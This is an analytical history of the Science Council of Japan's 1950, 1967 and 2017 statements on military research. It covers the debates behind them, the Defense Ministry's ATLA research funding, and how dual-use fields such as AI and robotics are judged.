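# The Science Council of Japan's statements against military research: 1950, 1967 and 2017

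## The Science Council of Japan and its declarations of 1950 and 1967

The Science Council of Japan (SCJ) represents the country's scholars in the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences, medicine and engineering. Its members declared in 1950, and again in 1967, that they would do no research for the purpose of war. In 2017 the SCJ affirmed both declarations, after the Defense Ministry began funding basic research at universities. The 1950 and 1967 declarations are short and define none of their terms, and much of the later argument in Japan over military research has been about how to interpret them.

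In July 1948 parliament passed the law creating the SCJ, which began work in January 1949. It grew out of three older institutions, the National Research Council, the Imperial Academy and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, according to Kimoto (2020), the president of Japan's History of Science Society. Until a recent change of legal form, it was an organ of the state with about 210 members, under the prime minister's jurisdiction but independent in its work. According to Kimoto's (2025) statement on the SCJ's independence, scientists elected the members directly until 1984. Since 2005 the sitting members have picked their successors. The General Assembly, the full meeting of members, adopted both early declarations by vote. A smaller board, the Executive Council, can also issue statements between assemblies.

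These statements are not binding, as The Japan Times pointed out in a 2017 editorial. But the astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi told an SCJ committee, in *On the Problems of Defense Ministry Funds*, that they influence government, society and above all the academic world. The best example of this influence is in nuclear research. In 1954 the SCJ asked that it be open, democratic and independent, and Parliament wrote those three principles into the Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955.

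During the war years, military officers regularly visited universities and pressed scientists into weapons work. The results Kimoto lists are poison gas, biological weapons, experiments on human beings, and research on death rays and an atomic bomb. In the 1930s the state had also silenced scholars whose legal and constitutional teaching it disliked. The new Science Council issued a founding statement on 22 January 1949. *Prospects from the Debates over the Science Council's Statements* (Inose 2016) reproduces the text, in which the members "strongly reflect" on the attitude that Japan's scientists had taken until then. The Japanese word, *hansei*, means critical self-examination as much as regret. The members also vow to work for peaceful reconstruction and human welfare, but the vow does not mention any particular weapon, laboratory or act.

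### The declaration of April 1950

The declaration of 28 April 1950 has two paragraphs. In the first, the members recall the founding statement of 1949 and its promise to make science a foundation of world peace. In the second, speaking as builders of a cultured nation and servants of world peace, they declare their firm determination never again to engage in "scientific research for the purpose of war". They do so because they do not want the calamity of war to return, and because they want to fulfil the 1949 promise and keep their integrity as scientists.

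That last phrase was a late substitution. The Science Council of Japan (2017) has reprinted the stenographic record of the afternoon's debate, which began with a longer and broader draft. Its proposers, the nuclear physicist Mitsuo Taketani and the geologist Shoji Ijiri, wanted members to refuse any research "thought to promote war or to cooperate with it", and to call on scientists at home and abroad to join them. A middle paragraph warned that Japanese scientists had to sense the danger of war once more. Speaking for the draft, Ijiri read out newspaper reports of American plans for permanent bases on Okinawa and of Japanese contractors signing up to build them. He also had petitions, including one that had arrived the day before with 631 signatures from research institutes.

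The most serious doubts came from Yoshio Nishina, the SCJ's vice-president, who had led the army's atomic bomb project during the war. Nishina shared the declaration's aim, but he had just been to the United States, where many scientists did classified research and told him that they had no way to reach their Soviet colleagues. He said that if one country used its scientists for war and another did not, the outcome of a war between them was obvious. He did not object to the declaration as a domestic act, but he feared that people abroad would laugh at it.

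Kisaburo Yokota, from the law division, went further, arguing that a one-sided renunciation was suicide and that a mutual promise was worth little without inspectors who could enter any suspect factory and stop the work. He moved that the SCJ instead recognise the need for effective international control of research that serves war. Ijiri replied that this was a different proposal altogether, since it meant doing the research and then managing it.

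The chairman, Naoto Kameyama, sought a compromise between them. He dropped the appeal to foreign scientists, which removed most of Nishina's difficulty. An engineer then asked whether "science" meant only nuclear physics. Ijiri answered that it meant all the sciences. He added that the words about promoting and cooperating with war could be misunderstood, and that "for the purpose of war" would be enough. Kameyama thought the new phrase very comprehensive. Yokota and another member then criticized the warning of imminent war as unfounded, and the middle paragraph was also cut. The members passed the amended text by a large majority in a show of hands, which was not counted.

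Kameyama's view of the new phrase is hard to accept. The old phrase covered research by its likely effect, whatever the researcher intended, while the new one applies a narrower test, the aim of the research. But the new phrase does fit what Ijiri had said at the start. He told the assembly that nobody was asking surgeons to give up surgery because armies need it, or physicists to stop studying the atom. He wanted each scientist to state an attitude according to conscience.

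The historian of science Shigeo Sugiyama explains in *Considering the Science Council of Japan's "2017 Statement"* (2017) how a statement of attitude was supposed to help prevent war. If scientists refused to do military research, it would produce no results for use in war, and war would become less likely. Taketani believed this. The "we" of the declaration were in practice university professors. That was less of a weakness in 1950 than it looks now, because Japan had no armed forces and few researchers in industry. The argument that refusal would make war less likely does not answer Nishina's objection about other countries.

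The Korean War broke out two months after the vote. That August the government set up a National Police Reserve, which by 1954 had become the Self-Defense Forces. Council members brought further drafts to the General Assembly in the early 1950s, including one against all preparation for war, and the assembly rejected several.

Scientists also applied the declaration unevenly. In 1952, the physicist Ukichiro Nakaya proposed research at Hokkaido University funded by the American military, and colleagues objected that this was military research. Nakaya moved the experiments to an institute under the Transport Ministry, still with American military funding, and according to Sugiyama, the criticism stopped.

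### The American army's grants

In September 1966 the Physical Society of Japan held the eighth International Conference on Semiconductors in Kyoto, and the SCJ lent its name as a sponsor. The US Army's research and development office for the Far East contributed $8,000, which was spent on air fares and living costs for participants from the United States, as the physicist Michiji Konuma explained in *Military Research, the Physical Society of Japan and the Science Council of Japan* (2016).

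The conference's executive committee had agreed to take the money in April 1966, and one of the organisers signed an agreement with an American colonel on 9 August. Konuma says that the society's leaders, the SCJ and nearly all the society's members knew nothing of this, and that the sum did not appear in the conference accounts. Shu Ono, who sat on the society's governing committee, writes in *On the Semiconductor Conference and the Problem of US Military Funds* that the executive committee never asked anyone for approval but had routinely sent out copies of its minutes, which makes this look more like inattention than concealment.

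The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* first reported the sponsorship on 5 May 1967, at the height of protest against the Vietnam War. Within three days a parliamentary committee had called in the SCJ's president, the physicist Shin'ichiro Tomonaga, to explain it. On 17 May the Education Ministry published figures for all the grants the same army office had made in Japan since 1959, which the SCJ gives in its reprint of the 1967 debate. There were 96 grants, worth $1.07 million in total (about ¥387 million). Universities received 73, and the rest went to research institutes, hospitals, learned societies and others.

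The terms were fairly light. Researchers had to send interim reports, acknowledge the US Army in publications and let the American government use any patents free of charge, according to Honda, a University of Tokyo physicist who campaigned against the money and wrote *On the Problem of Accepting Military Funds* that summer. When the army approached a researcher first, it wanted either work that was hard to do in the United States or a world authority in the field.

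Honda and others forced an extraordinary general meeting of the Physical Society on 9 September 1967, where members voted on four resolutions. They agreed that the army's contribution was regrettable and violated the SCJ's 1950 declaration, and that the organisers had acted wrongly. They also resolved that the society would accept no aid from any armed forces, Japanese or foreign, and have no other cooperative relations with them. They rejected the fourth resolution, which called for punishing those responsible.

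Some members had complained beforehand that nobody could tell what "cooperation" covered. Honda conceded the point and proposed settling cases one by one to build up precedents. The society did not agree on how to apply the resolution until May 1970, and the matter was on the agenda of nearly every committee meeting until then. Critics objected to the political meaning of taking money from an army, even for a purely scientific purpose. Two years after the vote, a physicist remarked that no one thought the $8,000 had turned the conference into military science.

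### The declaration of October 1967

On 20 October, six weeks after the physicists acted, the General Assembly considered its own declaration. Five SCJ committees had worked on the text but could not agree to sponsor it jointly, so four of their chairmen proposed it as individuals. The fifth, the chemist Shiro Akabori, withdrew his name. He said he would do no military research himself but would not vote for a statement that bound every scientist in the country. Yoichi Fukushima, who presented the draft, assured him that "we" meant only the members of the assembly. In 1950 Ijiri had accepted a broader reading, in which "we" could include Japan's scientists in general.

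Koji Fushimi, who had headed the Physical Society when it held the Kyoto conference, made the sharpest criticism of the text, though he did not oppose it. He began with an apology, then asked whether it was enough, after so many years, to repeat a moral principle. Physicists were quarrelling over particular cases, he said, and needed to know what they could and could not do. He asked whether the SCJ could lecture anyone while the Self-Defense Forces carried its Antarctic expeditions, and he raised the issue of money from the Asia Foundation, which the American press had linked to the CIA. He also described an American acquaintance who had gone to prison as a conscientious objector in the Second World War but saw nothing wrong with a research contract from the military. Without some standard from the SCJ, he said, disputes might bring physics research to a halt.

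Hajime Matsuura, from the same division, thought this missed the point, because journalists rather than scientists had exposed the American grants. He wanted the SCJ to express regret for that and to address the declaration to all the scientists of Japan, since rules about where to draw the line would be no use to people who felt no anger. The assembly rejected his amendment and passed the original text by 93 votes to 42, with 13 abstentions. One member said he hoped the 42 disliked the wording and were not in favour of military science, and the SCJ's record notes laughter. Another admitted that he had voted against the text only because Matsuura's amendment had failed.

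The 1967 statement is longer than the 1950 one. It opens with a warning that the results of science can always serve war, whatever the scientist intended, so researchers must stay on their guard. The second paragraph cites the American army's grants to the conference and to individuals as the reason for renewed resolve. The refusal follows and, as in 1950, applies to research "for the purpose of war".

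The SCJ published the text as a statement on not conducting scientific research "for military purposes", a title that sounds broader than the text itself, since armies do a good deal in peacetime. But the title is little evidence of intent. The draft's heading had referred to preventing the military use of research results. When members objected that the text contained no means of prevention, Fukushima explained that the committees had never given it a title and had made one up in desperation because the procedure required one. He was happy to change the heading as long as the text stayed the same. When the Science Council of Japan (2018) later presented its statements together, it printed the 1950 declaration in full but only the closing sentence of the 1967 one, omitting the warning about unintended use.

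### Defence, military money and later use

Neither declaration contains the word "defence". Sugiyama concludes from the 1950 debate that members tacitly meant all war, including wars of self-defence. That was easy to assume while Japan had no army. By 1967 the Self-Defense Forces had existed for thirteen years, and the General Assembly repeated the 1950 phrase without asking whether it covered research for them. A government that says it arms only to repel attack can deny that the purpose of its research is war. The SCJ member Tomohiro Hyodo replies in *Learning from the History of Scholarship* (2017) that the founders regretted having helped in a war that Japan had begun in the name of self-defence. If so, an exception for defence would allow much of the research they meant to rule out.

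The SCJ and the Physical Society took different positions on military-funded basic research within six weeks of each other. The physicists judged research by who funded it, while the SCJ continued to judge it by its purpose, even though military funding alone had prompted its declaration. During the SCJ's debate, one member argued that a grant for an individual's own research was different in kind from a subsidy to a conference. Honda thought that armies do not pay for things that do not interest them. He cited Yasuji Katsuki, a physiologist of hearing, whom the US Army turned away because hearing did not concern it and whom the US Air Force then funded. Honda also quoted an American officer to the effect that if the army supported a hundred scientists, it would be enough for one of them to help in an emergency. This is a fairly strong reason to refuse the money, but it does not show that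 the hundred scientists were doing research for the purpose of war.

The last gap concerns civilian work that others later put to military use. The 1967 statement mentions this danger in its opening paragraph but calls only for vigilance. That would not have helped Takagi, a medical researcher at Gunma University who studied the sense of smell. According to Honda, Takagi was dismayed to learn only afterwards that his findings had been used in a device for detecting hidden enemies in Vietnam by their scent.

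In 1967, Fukushima had asked the assembly to keep working out what should follow from the vote. According to the account in the Science Council of Japan's reprint, the council did not directly discuss either declaration again for half a century, until the Defense Ministry opened its own research programme in 2015.

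## The Defense Ministry's research funding and the statement of March 2017

The Defense Ministry made its first open call for basic research in July 2015. The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), which develops and buys equipment for the Self-Defense Forces, has run the programme since beginning work that October.

Until then the ministry had concentrated on equipment and had seldom done basic research itself. It had signed 32 joint research agreements with universities and public institutes since 2001, but it usually gave its partners no money. The ATLA official Asonuma explained in *A New Scheme for Taking Up Dual-Use Technology* (2015) that this was no longer enough because civilian and defence technology were becoming hard to tell apart. The ministry wanted to look broadly across basic research and use the best of it in equipment.

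The programme's budget was 300 million yen in fiscal 2015 and 600 million in 2016. It rose to 11 billion yen for fiscal 2017, which began a week after the SCJ issued its statement. The budget has stayed near that level since, and the draft for 2026 was the highest yet at 12.9 billion, according to ATLA's *Briefing on the Fiscal 2026 Call* (2026).

### How the programme works

ATLA chooses the research themes. In 2015, according to Asonuma, the ministry asked its roughly 600 researchers which basic technologies their ideas for future equipment would need. It checked the answers against its long-term development plans, consulted outside experts and published 28 themes. The 2026 list has 23, including a new one on medicine and biomedical engineering, which covers trauma care, infectious disease, regenerative medicine and post-traumatic stress disorder.

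Researchers may propose any basic research within a theme, except pure scholarship that has no aim beyond finding the truth. ATLA's *Call Guidelines for the Grant Form* (2026) also exclude applied research and development.

Researchers at universities, public institutes and companies can apply if their employer agrees. The lead researcher must be a Japanese citizen. A committee of outside experts, such as university professors, reads the applications, interviews a shortlist and picks the winners around October. It gives particular weight to originality and the wider effects of the results, and usefulness for defence equipment is not a criterion. In 2015, however, ministry staff scored the applications first, partly on how each one related to the ministry's own research and policies, and their scores counted towards the shortlist.

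The largest awards pay up to 2 billion yen in total over a maximum of five years. Two smaller types of award last up to three years and pay at most 52 million or 13 million yen a year. These sums include the institution's overheads.

At first ATLA funded all the research through contracts. In fiscal 2025 it added grants of any size up to the same 2 billion yen limit, which are open to universities and public institutes but not to companies. The contracts and grants differ mainly in their ownership terms.

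| | Contract | Grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the money | The lead researcher's institution | The researchers, though their institutions manage it |
| Patents | The institution can keep them if it accepts certain conditions | The researchers own them, but the state can require a free licence in the public interest |
| Equipment bought | ATLA owns it once the project ends and normally takes it back | The researchers donate it to their institution at once |

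ATLA may lend the equipment back after a contract ends, so a university laboratory may be using instruments on loan from the Defense Ministry.

An ATLA researcher with the title of adviser follows each project while it is under way. Advisers can suggest changes, but they may not alter a plan against the researcher's will, and they may give firmer "guidance" only to prevent fraud or research misconduct. The outside committee evaluates each project at the end and, if it lasts more than three years, usually also in the middle. After a mid-term evaluation, ATLA can raise or cut the funding, or stop the project.

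Researchers are free to publish, but they must acknowledge the funding and make sure that publication will not harm a patent application. They must also notify ATLA before publishing a paper in a leading journal or announcing results to the press. ATLA says it needs the notice to prepare for questions and will not use it to block either. It promises never to give the researchers secret information or classify their results. An award does not oblige anyone to join a later defence project.

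### How the SCJ wrote its statement

The SCJ set up a Committee on National Security and Scientific Research in May 2016. Its chairman was Atsushi Sugita, a professor in the law faculty of Hosei University. Takashi Onishi, one of the other fourteen members, was president of both the SCJ and Toyohashi University of Technology. A researcher at Toyohashi held one of the first ATLA awards, for a sheet that absorbs toxic gases.

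The committee met eleven times between 24 June 2016 and 7 March 2017. It heard from two ATLA officials in November and presented its interim conclusions at a public forum in February. Many people at the forum wanted the SCJ to "uphold" the declarations of 1950 and 1967. Sugita's draft instead used *keisho suru*, which means to inherit or carry on, and the official English translation uses "affirm".

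Sugita defended his choice at the last meeting, which the minutes of the Science Council of Japan (SCJ), *Committee on National Security and Scientific Research, Eleventh Meeting* (2017), record in full. He said that merely upholding the old statements would leave the question of self-defence open, and that governments have described nearly all their military activity as self-defence since a treaty outlawed war in 1928. He relied on Article 23 of the constitution, which guarantees academic freedom, rather than Article 9, which renounces war, because the country and the committee were divided over what Article 9 permits. He thought the SCJ should carry on its founders' regret that the state had been able to mobilise scholarship.

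Toshimitsu Komatsu, an emeritus professor at Kyushu University, objected that carrying on the declarations unchanged meant rejecting all military research, which would make the rest of the statement pointless. He also asked where it would leave scientists in companies and in the Defense Ministry's laboratories, whom the SCJ also represents. He wanted an exception for self-defence. Juichi Yamagiwa, the president of Kyoto University, complained instead that the new verb had softened the text considerably, though he accepted that the committee could agree on nothing firmer.

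Tadashi Kobayashi of Osaka University found Sugita's reasoning sound but said that ordinary readers would never get it from the verb alone. Another member, Keisuke Hanaki, preferred not to elaborate, since a fuller explanation would only bring out more disagreement. The committee left the verb unexplained in both the statement and the longer accompanying report. It probably could not have reached agreement otherwise, but universities received a text whose most important verb could mean quite different things.

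The members also disagreed about whether to list the faults in ATLA's programme. Yamagiwa worried that if the SCJ did so, it would seem to promise its approval once ATLA had corrected them. Onishi wanted them listed because university presidents need criteria for deciding whether to let a researcher apply. Sugita said that neither side could persuade the other, so he had written that the programme had many problems. He added that if a university saw the problems and still wanted to apply, the SCJ could not look after it.

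The committee planned to put the statement to the General Assembly in April. The SCJ's rules had delegated such decisions to the Executive Council, but Sugita argued that the Assembly could and should make this one. He said that members and the public cared a great deal about the subject, that the whole SCJ had debated it, and that a vote of the full membership would be more legitimate and transparent. Akio Komorida, a legal scholar on the committee, supported the plan but warned that nobody could tell what might happen, because the Assembly had hardly debated and voted on anything in recent years.

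The Executive Council, on which seven of the committee's fifteen members sat, adopted the statement on 24 March, three weeks before the Assembly met. The full membership had voted on the declarations of 1950 and 1967, and by Sugita's own argument, the lack of such a vote made the new statement weaker.

### What the SCJ argued and what it asked for

The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) argues that science can develop soundly only if researchers can choose their own direction and publish their results. In military security research, which the next section defines, the government may want more control over the direction of the work and over secrecy, both during a project and afterwards. The SCJ therefore sees a "tension" between such research at universities and academic freedom. Komorida had explained to the committee that this word was meant to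 remind scientists that others might use their work for unintended purposes, not to prohibit the research.

The SCJ objects that ATLA invites and reviews proposals with the clear aim of developing future equipment, and that ATLA officials, rather than outside experts, manage the research while it is going on. The SCJ calls this government intervention and concludes that the programme "has many problems". It wants more money for civilian research instead.

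Kobayashi had pointed out that governments steer research all the time and that Japan's civilian funding agencies also commission work for set purposes, so the SCJ had to explain why military steering was worse. In response, the committee softened the draft's claim that governments "tend to" restrict or mobilise research, changing "tend to" to "sometimes" in the final Japanese text. The English translation uses "often", which undoes the change.

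The committee's report, *On Research for Military Security* (2017), gives some of the missing explanation. Military research tends to require more secrecy, which could hinder joint work with foreign colleagues and students and limit the careers open to young researchers. Military budgets are also less constrained by economic conditions than other budgets, so a growing military share of research funding could leave less money for other science. These are reasons for universities in particular to be careful, and the committee focused mainly on universities because they had done little military research before.

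The SCJ makes these requests:

- Researchers and institutions should consider the source of the money, among other conditions, before a project begins.
- Each university or research institute should set up a system to review, on technical and ethical grounds, any proposal that might count as military security research. The reviewers should look at its aims, methods and possible applications.
- Learned societies should draw up guidelines suited to their own fields.
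- Scientists, institutions and societies should go on discussing the question with the public, and the SCJ promises to lead the discussion.

The 2017 statement forbids nothing and leaves universities to review applications. Newspapers have often called it a ban on military research, understandably, because it carries on the SCJ's two earlier refusals. Sugita explicitly told the committee that the draft did not tell universities to refuse all ATLA money. Iwao Sato, another legal scholar on the committee, added that a university was also free to rule out a whole funding programme without examining each project. A university that refused every ATLA application and one that approved some after review could therefore both claim to be following the SCJ.

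### How far ATLA's rules answer the objections

ATLA's rules almost fully address the concern about secrecy. The agency promises never to restrict publication, even after a project has ended, and it rejects projects meant to stay unpublished. The SCJ deserves some of the credit, since Onishi told the committee that its debate had already led to changes in the rules, which by then allowed publication almost without conditions. The SCJ's statement did not mention this improvement.

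Openness to foreign researchers is less certain. Asonuma wrote in 2015 that people of any nationality could take part in a project, but only a Japanese citizen can lead one. Since 2026, the institutions of shortlisted applicants have had to report how they guard against technology leaks, and ATLA can ask them to do more. Other ministries can impose the same checks on their own programmes, so they are not unique to military funding.

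The SCJ's objection to the purpose of the funding still largely holds. Outside experts now choose the projects without asking whether the army could use them, but ATLA still picks themes that it expects to help defence research. Its guidelines present even the freedom to publish as part of a strategy for keeping Japan technologically superior. ATLA's briefing also describes a separate scheme for finding promising results in basic research and developing them for defence use. A scientist could therefore work for five years without interference and still be doing what the SCJ objected to. ATLA could hardly meet this objection without giving up its reason for funding the research.

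The SCJ also objected that ATLA's own employees supervised the projects. In 2015 the ministry expected its programme officers to steer projects towards defence applications. The present advisers have far less power on paper, but they are still ATLA employees. Onishi had suggested giving the job to outside scientists, but ATLA has not done so.

Onishi also reported that ATLA's staff visited his own university once a year, listened to a progress report and asked for no changes. This is useful evidence, but it concerns a single project worth 3 to 4 million yen a year, and a university with 2 billion yen at stake might feel more pressure. In 2020 the SCJ responded to ATLA's assurances by saying that actual practice had to be examined. That is fair, but it also applies to the SCJ, whose committee had called the intervention considerable without interviewing the award holders. Sugita admitted that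 it would have been better to hear from them.

ATLA's rules have no bearing on the SCJ's last point, that the money should go to civilian research. The award holder at Toyohashi was an assistant professor who received a basic research allowance of 200,000 yen a year from the university. Onishi thought the assistant professor would probably not have applied to ATLA if he had won an ordinary civilian grant for the same work. Sugita observed that nobody had shown the committee at any of its meetings that basic research does better on a military budget. Onishi himself saw no need for ATLA to expand in basic research and thought it should stick to applied work.

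This seems the strongest part of the SCJ's case, but it is an argument to put to the government, which divides up the budget, and it is of little help to a university considering an application. Hiroto Yasuura of Kyushu University made a similar point to the committee on 7 March, saying that if the SCJ seriously wanted to redirect the money, it should address the government directly, which would take another year of debate.

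## Which research counts as military: dual-use technology, AI and robotics

In its 2017 statement the SCJ asked universities to review "military security research", which it briefly defined as research that concerns national security by military means. The committee coined the term because its members could not agree on a familiar one. Some disliked "military research" because the Defense Ministry avoids the word "military" and they felt using it would pass judgement on the work. Others thought "security research" could mean almost anything. Sugiyama, who recounts the exchange, uses "military research" because he thinks the new term means the same thing.

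The committee was more specific in its report of April 2017. According to its list, which the SCJ repeated in *Responses of Research Institutions and Learned Societies* (2020), military security research may include:

- research that aims directly at military use
- research that a military body pays for
- research with results that a military might use.

Because the wording is "may", a project that fits one of these descriptions is a candidate for review, and the reviewers can still approve it. The list is also open-ended. In October 2015, according to the SCJ's minutes, Komorida had given the General Assembly a longer list that also included war as an object of study and members of the armed forces as research partners.

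### Possible military use

The committee admitted that possible military use was the hardest of the three to define. Sugiyama illustrates the difficulty with examples from engineering. A fighter aircraft is plainly military, but its engines contain titanium alloys that airliners also use, and its wings contain the carbon fibre found in golf clubs. Military and civilian work become harder to distinguish as one moves from the finished weapon to its parts and materials. People who ask whether research on screws is military too are usually suggesting that the whole exercise is absurd.

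In Clause 6 of its *Code of Conduct for Scientists*, revised in January 2013, the SCJ tells scientists to recognise that others may abuse their results for destructive acts, and to choose socially acceptable ways of doing and publishing research. But the SCJ has since said that it did not write the clause with military security research in mind.

"Dual use" has two meanings, which Shishin Kawamoto of Hokkaido University distinguishes in a study of dual use and science communication (fiscal 2021). The older meaning is technology that serves both civilian and military ends. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, people also began to use the term for research that terrorists or other individuals might misuse. Kawamoto notes in a later study that the SCJ was reviewing dual use when two teams produced their controversial bird flu papers in 2011. The SCJ's clause on dual use fits that sort of danger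 better than it fits a defence ministry's research grants. Onishi told the assembly in 2015 that the clause was hard to interpret, and he wrongly remembered it as mentioning weapons of mass destruction.

The committee counted basic research as military security research if it is meant to lead to military use, rejecting the simpler rule many scientists have hoped for, that basic research is never military. That seems right, because a funder who wants a weapon may well start by paying for basic science. But the committee did not say whose intention counts. A chemist with an ATLA contract may want only to understand a material, while ATLA wants to know whether the material would help in future equipment.

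### A contest for disaster robots

Robotics shows that research can fit one of the three descriptions without fitting the others. Four Japanese teams took part in the June 2015 final of a contest for disaster-response robots run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Onishi told the assembly that the Japanese government had arranged for the teams to take no American military money because of public opinion at home. The government paid for their research and travel through NEDO, its agency for energy and industrial technology.

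The teams were building robots for disaster relief, so their work had no direct military aim. NEDO, not a military body, paid for it, although DARPA was still running the contest. But the change of funder did not make the robots any less useful to an army. A machine that can cross a wrecked building could presumably cross a battlefield, and in 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had named robotics among the civilian technologies that American forces needed to adopt quickly.

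Onishi defended the teams on different grounds. He said that people broadly accept armed forces helping in disasters, and that disaster relief is not the main job of the Self-Defense Forces under Japanese law. He contrasted this with the new Defense Ministry funding, which sought research related to the Forces' main job.

That funding now covers a good deal of AI and robotics. The first theme on ATLA's draft list for 2026 is AI and its uses. The next three are brain science that could extend human abilities, human augmentation together with virtual reality and telexistence (acting at a distance through a robot), and the control of several unmanned vehicles at once. In slides for a workshop on dual use, a lecturer at Kanazawa Medical University (2023) gave one reason for the interest. He divided a weapon into the part that destroys, the part that launches it, the part that carries it and the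 part that operates the whole. In his view, the first three have little room left to improve, and AI belongs to the fourth.

If a university team proposes a method for steering a group of drones and ATLA funds it, the project is a candidate for review whatever the team intends. If a civilian agency funds the same method, the only reason to review it is its possible military use, which the university has to guess. Sugita expected this difficulty and told the committee that money from other ministries might one day support work with military uses, and that the funder was only the first thing a reviewer was likely to notice.

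Reviewers may also disagree about whether a military use is objectionable. For example, the robot suit HAL helps patients with degenerative nerve disease to move. Masanori Fukushima has argued for a pledge to keep it out of all military research because it could give soldiers superhuman strength. Sugiyama doubts that the public would agree to forbid a suit that only lightened a soldier's load.

### Judging research before it begins

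The committee argued that because scientists cannot fully control what others do with their results (the "exit" from research), they should be careful at the "entrance" and look first at a project's purpose and funding.

This is a good reason to ask about aims and funders, which a university can usually find out when an application arrives. But it gives little reason to think that review can deal with possible military use, because reviewers decide before the research starts, when the least is known about its uses.

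A university that answered an SCJ survey in 2018 made a similar objection. It wrote that any research can serve peace or war, so restrictions based on the funder, the partner or the label "basic" will not stop military use. It preferred open publication and continuing debate among researchers about how to prevent such use. Sugiyama agrees that the funder does not determine whether research is put to military use. If the military stops funding a technology with a civilian market, development may slow but will continue, and armies can read the published papers.

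The physicist Yasushi Suto, whom Sugiyama quotes, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Because nobody can separate basic from defence research by its content, he would define defence research by who pays for it and keep universities well away from it. He adds that he is not judging whether defence research is good or bad. The great merit of Suto's rule is that anyone can apply it, but it would have allowed the disaster robots and would stop a harmless project funded by ATLA.

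The SCJ takes a position between these two. In 2020 it considered an example from a learned society: research on how people behave in disasters and how to support them. The SCJ said that this was not automatically military security research. It said that the university should examine the funding scheme if a military body paid for the research, and review the project itself if the results might have military uses. The SCJ hoped that universities would publish their decisions so that common standards could develop from actual cases. This approach is sensible, but it gave the first universities to try it very little guidance.

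Some universities also objected that limits on research violate academic freedom. The SCJ replied that academic freedom does not entitle each scientist to do whatever research they choose. The scientific community already regulates itself, for example through ethics rules in the life sciences, and the SCJ sees review of military research as another form of self-regulation. The ethics rules do show that a university can review research without destroying academic freedom. But rules on human subjects rest on wide agreement about what would wrong a patient, and Japanese scientists have no such agreement about defence.

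The disagreement is sharpest over research for self-defence. Onishi and several colleagues thought scientists could legitimately do research for the country's defence. One committee member went further, calling such research a duty, and argued that an SCJ prohibition would therefore itself restrict academic freedom. The committee replied that technology for self-defence is often hard to distinguish from technology for attack.

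This reply is true but incomplete. A radar or a missile can serve either purpose, yet someone who thinks Japan may defend itself will conclude that Japan needs radars and missiles. The committee argued more convincingly that the right of self-defence does not determine where the research should happen. A country may need an army and still have good reasons to keep its universities open and independent of military funding. In a 2016 paper that Sugiyama cites, Onishi himself pointed out that Japan already spends about 700 billion yen a year on competitive civilian research grants, and suggested that the ministry apply the published results to defence equipment.

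The public seems closer to Onishi than to the SCJ's older declarations. In a Cabinet Office poll in late 2022, 83.6% of respondents favoured using the advanced technology of universities and companies for defence, according to Kyakkan Nippon's *Eight in Ten Favour Defence Use of Science and Technology* (2023). The question was about using technology, though, so a respondent could say yes and still not want the Defense Ministry to fund university laboratories.

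### Two critics of the SCJ's approach

Sugiyama's main criticism is that the SCJ has changed the question it asks about research. People used to argue about whether research was military, assuming that military research was always wrong. The committee asks whether research is appropriate, which implies that some military research may be acceptable and some civilian research may not. He sees this as a way of coping with a divided profession. But he also thinks the SCJ lost some of the concern scientists had in 1950 and 1967 about what military research would do to the world, since the 2017 committee worried mostly about its effects on universities.

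Sugiyama therefore fears that universities will become a sanctuary whose scholars avoid military research themselves but ignore it everywhere else. The Defense Ministry requested about 139 billion yen for research and development in its 2017 budget, including 2.1 billion yen for an electromagnetic gun. A specialist advising the US Congress had just questioned whether the American version of the gun was worth the money. Sugiyama knows of nobody in Japan who raised the same question about the ministry's plan, even among opponents of the much smaller ATLA programme.

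He wants controls at the point of use, somewhat like existing export controls on sensitive technology, that bind the Defense Ministry as well as foreign buyers. Scholars would help the public judge particular weapons and uses. He admits that it is probably impossible to define in general what to forbid. If a civilian drone method ended up in a weapon, his proposal would do more about it than any university committee could, but it needs a government willing to accept the controls.

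Hitoshi Yoshioka, a historian of science at Kyushu University, criticized the usual case against military research in *Toward Comprehensive Disarmament for Japan* (July 2017). Ikeuchi's version, which he took as the standard one, holds that the constitution forbids armaments, that military research contributes to killing and damages science, and that the SCJ has already refused it twice. Yoshioka thought this case was unrealistic and inward-looking because it would reach the same conclusion however dangerous Japan's situation became, and would interest few people outside universities.

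He nevertheless agreed that universities should refuse such work. He thought Japan and the American forces based there already had far more military power than the country's defence required, and he wanted Japan to reduce its support for the American forces and stop strengthening its own. He also argued that Japan gets most of its military technology from American manufacturers and has never really needed its universities for it. He therefore wanted the government to abolish the ATLA programme. He thought this would achieve more than persuading universities not to apply, because companies and national institutes would still take the money if universities refused it.

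Unlike the SCJ's appeal to academic freedom, Yoshioka's argument applies to company laboratories. But it depends on his estimate of the threats facing Japan in 2017. Someone who thinks those threats were greater than he estimated, or have grown since, could accept his reasoning and support the programme.

### What the learned societies said

In January 2020, the SCJ surveyed all 2,037 learned societies registered with it on how they had responded to the statement, and 379 (18.6%) replied. Of these, 93.7% had no rule or policy on military security research for membership, conference talks or journal papers. Only 28 had discussed the subject. Three societies, all in science and engineering, had settled on a policy.

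The SCJ warned that many of the societies closest to military research had probably not replied, perhaps because their interests made answering awkward. The 93.7% is therefore a poor guide to the fields where rules would matter most. The SCJ also removed the societies' names, so readers cannot tell whether any robotics or AI society took part.

One materials science society has detailed guidelines that classify research as military if its content bears directly on weapons; the funder alone is not enough to decide. The society refuses papers, talks and prize nominations based on such research, and does not organise visits to defence factories. Another society asks authors to state whether their results could be turned into weapons. A third declines to regulate its members' research and relies on open publication.

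An engineering society doubted that anyone could write a proper guideline. It replied that nearly all engineering technology can be converted to military use in some way, and that a badly drawn limit could hold back healthy research. It preferred to restrain the development of lethal weapons through openness, outside scrutiny and a sense of ethics. *Research on Dual-Use Character of Emerging Technology and Its Social Control*, by Shinichi Kobayashi and Mitsuaki Hosono, likewise starts from the view that all advanced technology is more or less dual-use. This is a serious objection to judging research by its possible uses, but it does not apply to the other two descriptions, since a society can still recognise a paper on warhead design.

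The clearest comment on AI came from a research institute working across information technology, which answered the SCJ's separate survey of institutions in 2018. The institute said that some of its AI and information security projects could look like military research to outsiders, and asked the SCJ to bear this in mind.

### The president's letter of July 2022

On 22 July 2022, the science minister, Takayuki Kobayashi, asked the SCJ's president, Takaaki Kajita, what scientists should bear in mind when working on AI and quantum technology, and how they should approach research in fields where dual use is unavoidable. Kajita's reply, which a subcommittee and the Executive Council had checked, is dated 25 July.

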